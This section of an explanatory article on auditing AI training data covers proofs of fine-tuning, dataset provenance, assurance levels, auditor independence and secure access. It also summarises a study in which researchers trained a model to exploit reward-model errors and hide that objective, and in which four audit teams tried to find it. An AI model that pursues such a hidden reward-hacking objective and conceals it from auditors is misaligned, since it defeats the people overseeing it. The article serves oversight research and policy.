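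The technique is becoming practical for small jobs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that each step of fine-tuning took 17 to 31 seconds to prove. The step proofs can be combined into a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to check. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take between two and four days. But the method covers a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. It doesn't show what data the original model was pretrained on, and most of the training data is used in pretraining.

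Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, say that proving every step of training is generally impractical for large language models. Their system instead links a finished model to a dataset that an authority has signed. For instance, a hospital could sign a set of patient records, and a developer could then prove that its model was linked to those records without revealing them. They report producing a proof in less than a second.

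The proof is probably faster because it doesn't follow the training itself, but that omission also gives an auditor less assurance that the developer used only the approved data. This might be enough for a regulator that mainly wants to know whether a medical model learned from the right hospital's records, but it should not satisfy an author who suspects that a developer used pirated books as well as licensed ones.

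### Four teams look for a hidden objective

All these checks start from the data. An auditor can also start from a model's behavior and look for its cause. Anthropic tested how much it helps to have access to the training data when doing this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, one group of researchers trained a model to have a secret flaw and challenged four teams to find it.

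The flaw concerned reward models, the programs that imitate human ratings during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught the model about them through made-up documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

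The teams knew none of this. They had different kinds of access:

| Team | Training data | How the team examined the model | Found the objective? | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Looked at its internal workings | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Questioned it and looked at its internal workings | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Yes | Questioned it | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | No | Questioned it | No | 70 or more |

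The incriminating documents made up only one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents the teams received, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 3 percent chance of including one. The successful teams found them with clues from the model. Team 3, for example, got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study about them, which were obvious terms to search for in the data. (The team actually reached the documents slightly sooner through an odd coincidence of invented names, but it was already planning the other search.)

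Team 4 noticed many strange habits in the model but could not explain them. It identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors that came from the hidden objective. According to Marks and colleagues, the team could not rule out that someone had trained the model to have each habit separately. It could have ruled this out by looking at the training data.

Comparing Team 3 with Team 4 best indicates how much the data helped, because Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them. The comparison is imperfect because Team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic, and insiders may have had a better idea of where to look. There were also only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds. Marks and colleagues believe that Team 4 could have solved the puzzle without the data, since the model would describe the Oxford study in detail if asked.

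The game was also easier than a real audit because the documents stated the fictional mistakes outright, so a keyword search could find them. A real model might pick up a bad objective from thousands of examples that each look normal. And the researchers who ran the game handed over the incriminating documents. A dishonest developer would remove them first, leaving the auditors in much the same position as Team 4.

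Still, the results suggest that auditors should be able to question a model and search its training data in the same investigation. Documents planted at a rate of 250 in a billion would be 400 times rarer than the ones in the game. A random sample would likely miss them, but their rarity matters little if the auditor can search the data and knows what to look for.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit report can mean anything from a few weeks of reading to years of close inspection. To make the difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Their levels cover all of a company's safety and security work, but access to training inputs increases at each one:

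| Level | Duration | Access to training inputs | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about its training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the data and samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
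| 3: high | Several years | All of the data, plus records of computing use | Several million dollars a year | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for every developer of advanced AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. When they published the proposal in January 2026, they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

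Auditors would get all the training data only at level 3. At level 2, they could estimate how much unlicensed or illegal material was in the part they saw, but they would have to assume that this part was representative and that the company wasn't deceiving them. A company could pass a level 1 audit without showing anyone a single training document. A company that announces a successful audit should therefore say which level it passed.

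Level 3 also introduces compute accounting, in which auditors add up how a company has used its chips. If the declared training runs account for only 70 percent of the available computing time, the auditors can ask how the company used the other 30 percent. This is a promising way to find a secret training run. It would not reveal a few hundred undisclosed documents in a declared run, because they would add almost nothing to the computing time.

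### Who pays the auditor

Better tools won't help if auditors are afraid to report what they find. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because the auditor may still hope to be rehired. They want companies and auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want a waiting period before people move from one to the other. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They call for progress on new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

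Some ordinary independence rules are hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, regulators often worry when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees. A firm would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 percent, even if they all paid the same amount, and there are only a few leading AI developers. Many people with the right expertise also own shares in those developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the company from leading its audit, but would let them work on part of it if they disclosed the stake.

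Contracts are another weak point because AI companies usually negotiate separate, confidential terms with each evaluator, which lets them shop for a lenient one. Sometimes outsiders don't learn who the evaluator was. Standard terms would make it harder to shop around, and so would a body that inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of American public companies. Rechecks helped keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, and such a body could arrange them for AI audits. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, though the proposals would also restrict those organizations.

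### How to let an auditor in

Some of developers' reasons for keeping their training data secret are legitimate. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report produced with Google's support, lists seven security risks of outside access, including theft of the model, accidental leaks, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. It describes three levels of access, with evaluators seeing descriptions of the training data at the middle level and the full data at the highest. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promises evaluators "sufficient access", but that nobody has agreed on what that means.

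Other industries already let outsiders examine secrets. When one company considers buying another, it may send a small "clean team" to study confidential files in a "clean room". The team can't take the files away or use them in their ordinary jobs. AI auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices, on computers the developer supplies and monitors. Different auditors could examine different parts of the data, so that no one person could work out how the whole dataset was put together. Confidentiality agreements would make auditors liable for leaks.

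The auditor also needs to keep its search terms secret, because a developer that sees them can remove the matching documents before the next audit. One possible solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that can process data without exposing it to the people who run the machine. The auditor could send a private search into the enclave and receive only the number of matching documents, so neither side would see the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protecting both sides this way in evaluations, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

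A developer may still refuse to show an auditor some of its records. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion and say so in the report, and an independent body should settle disputes. They also recommend protecting and rewarding employees who report hidden systems. An employee who helped assemble the training data may be the only person who can tell an auditor that document E existed.
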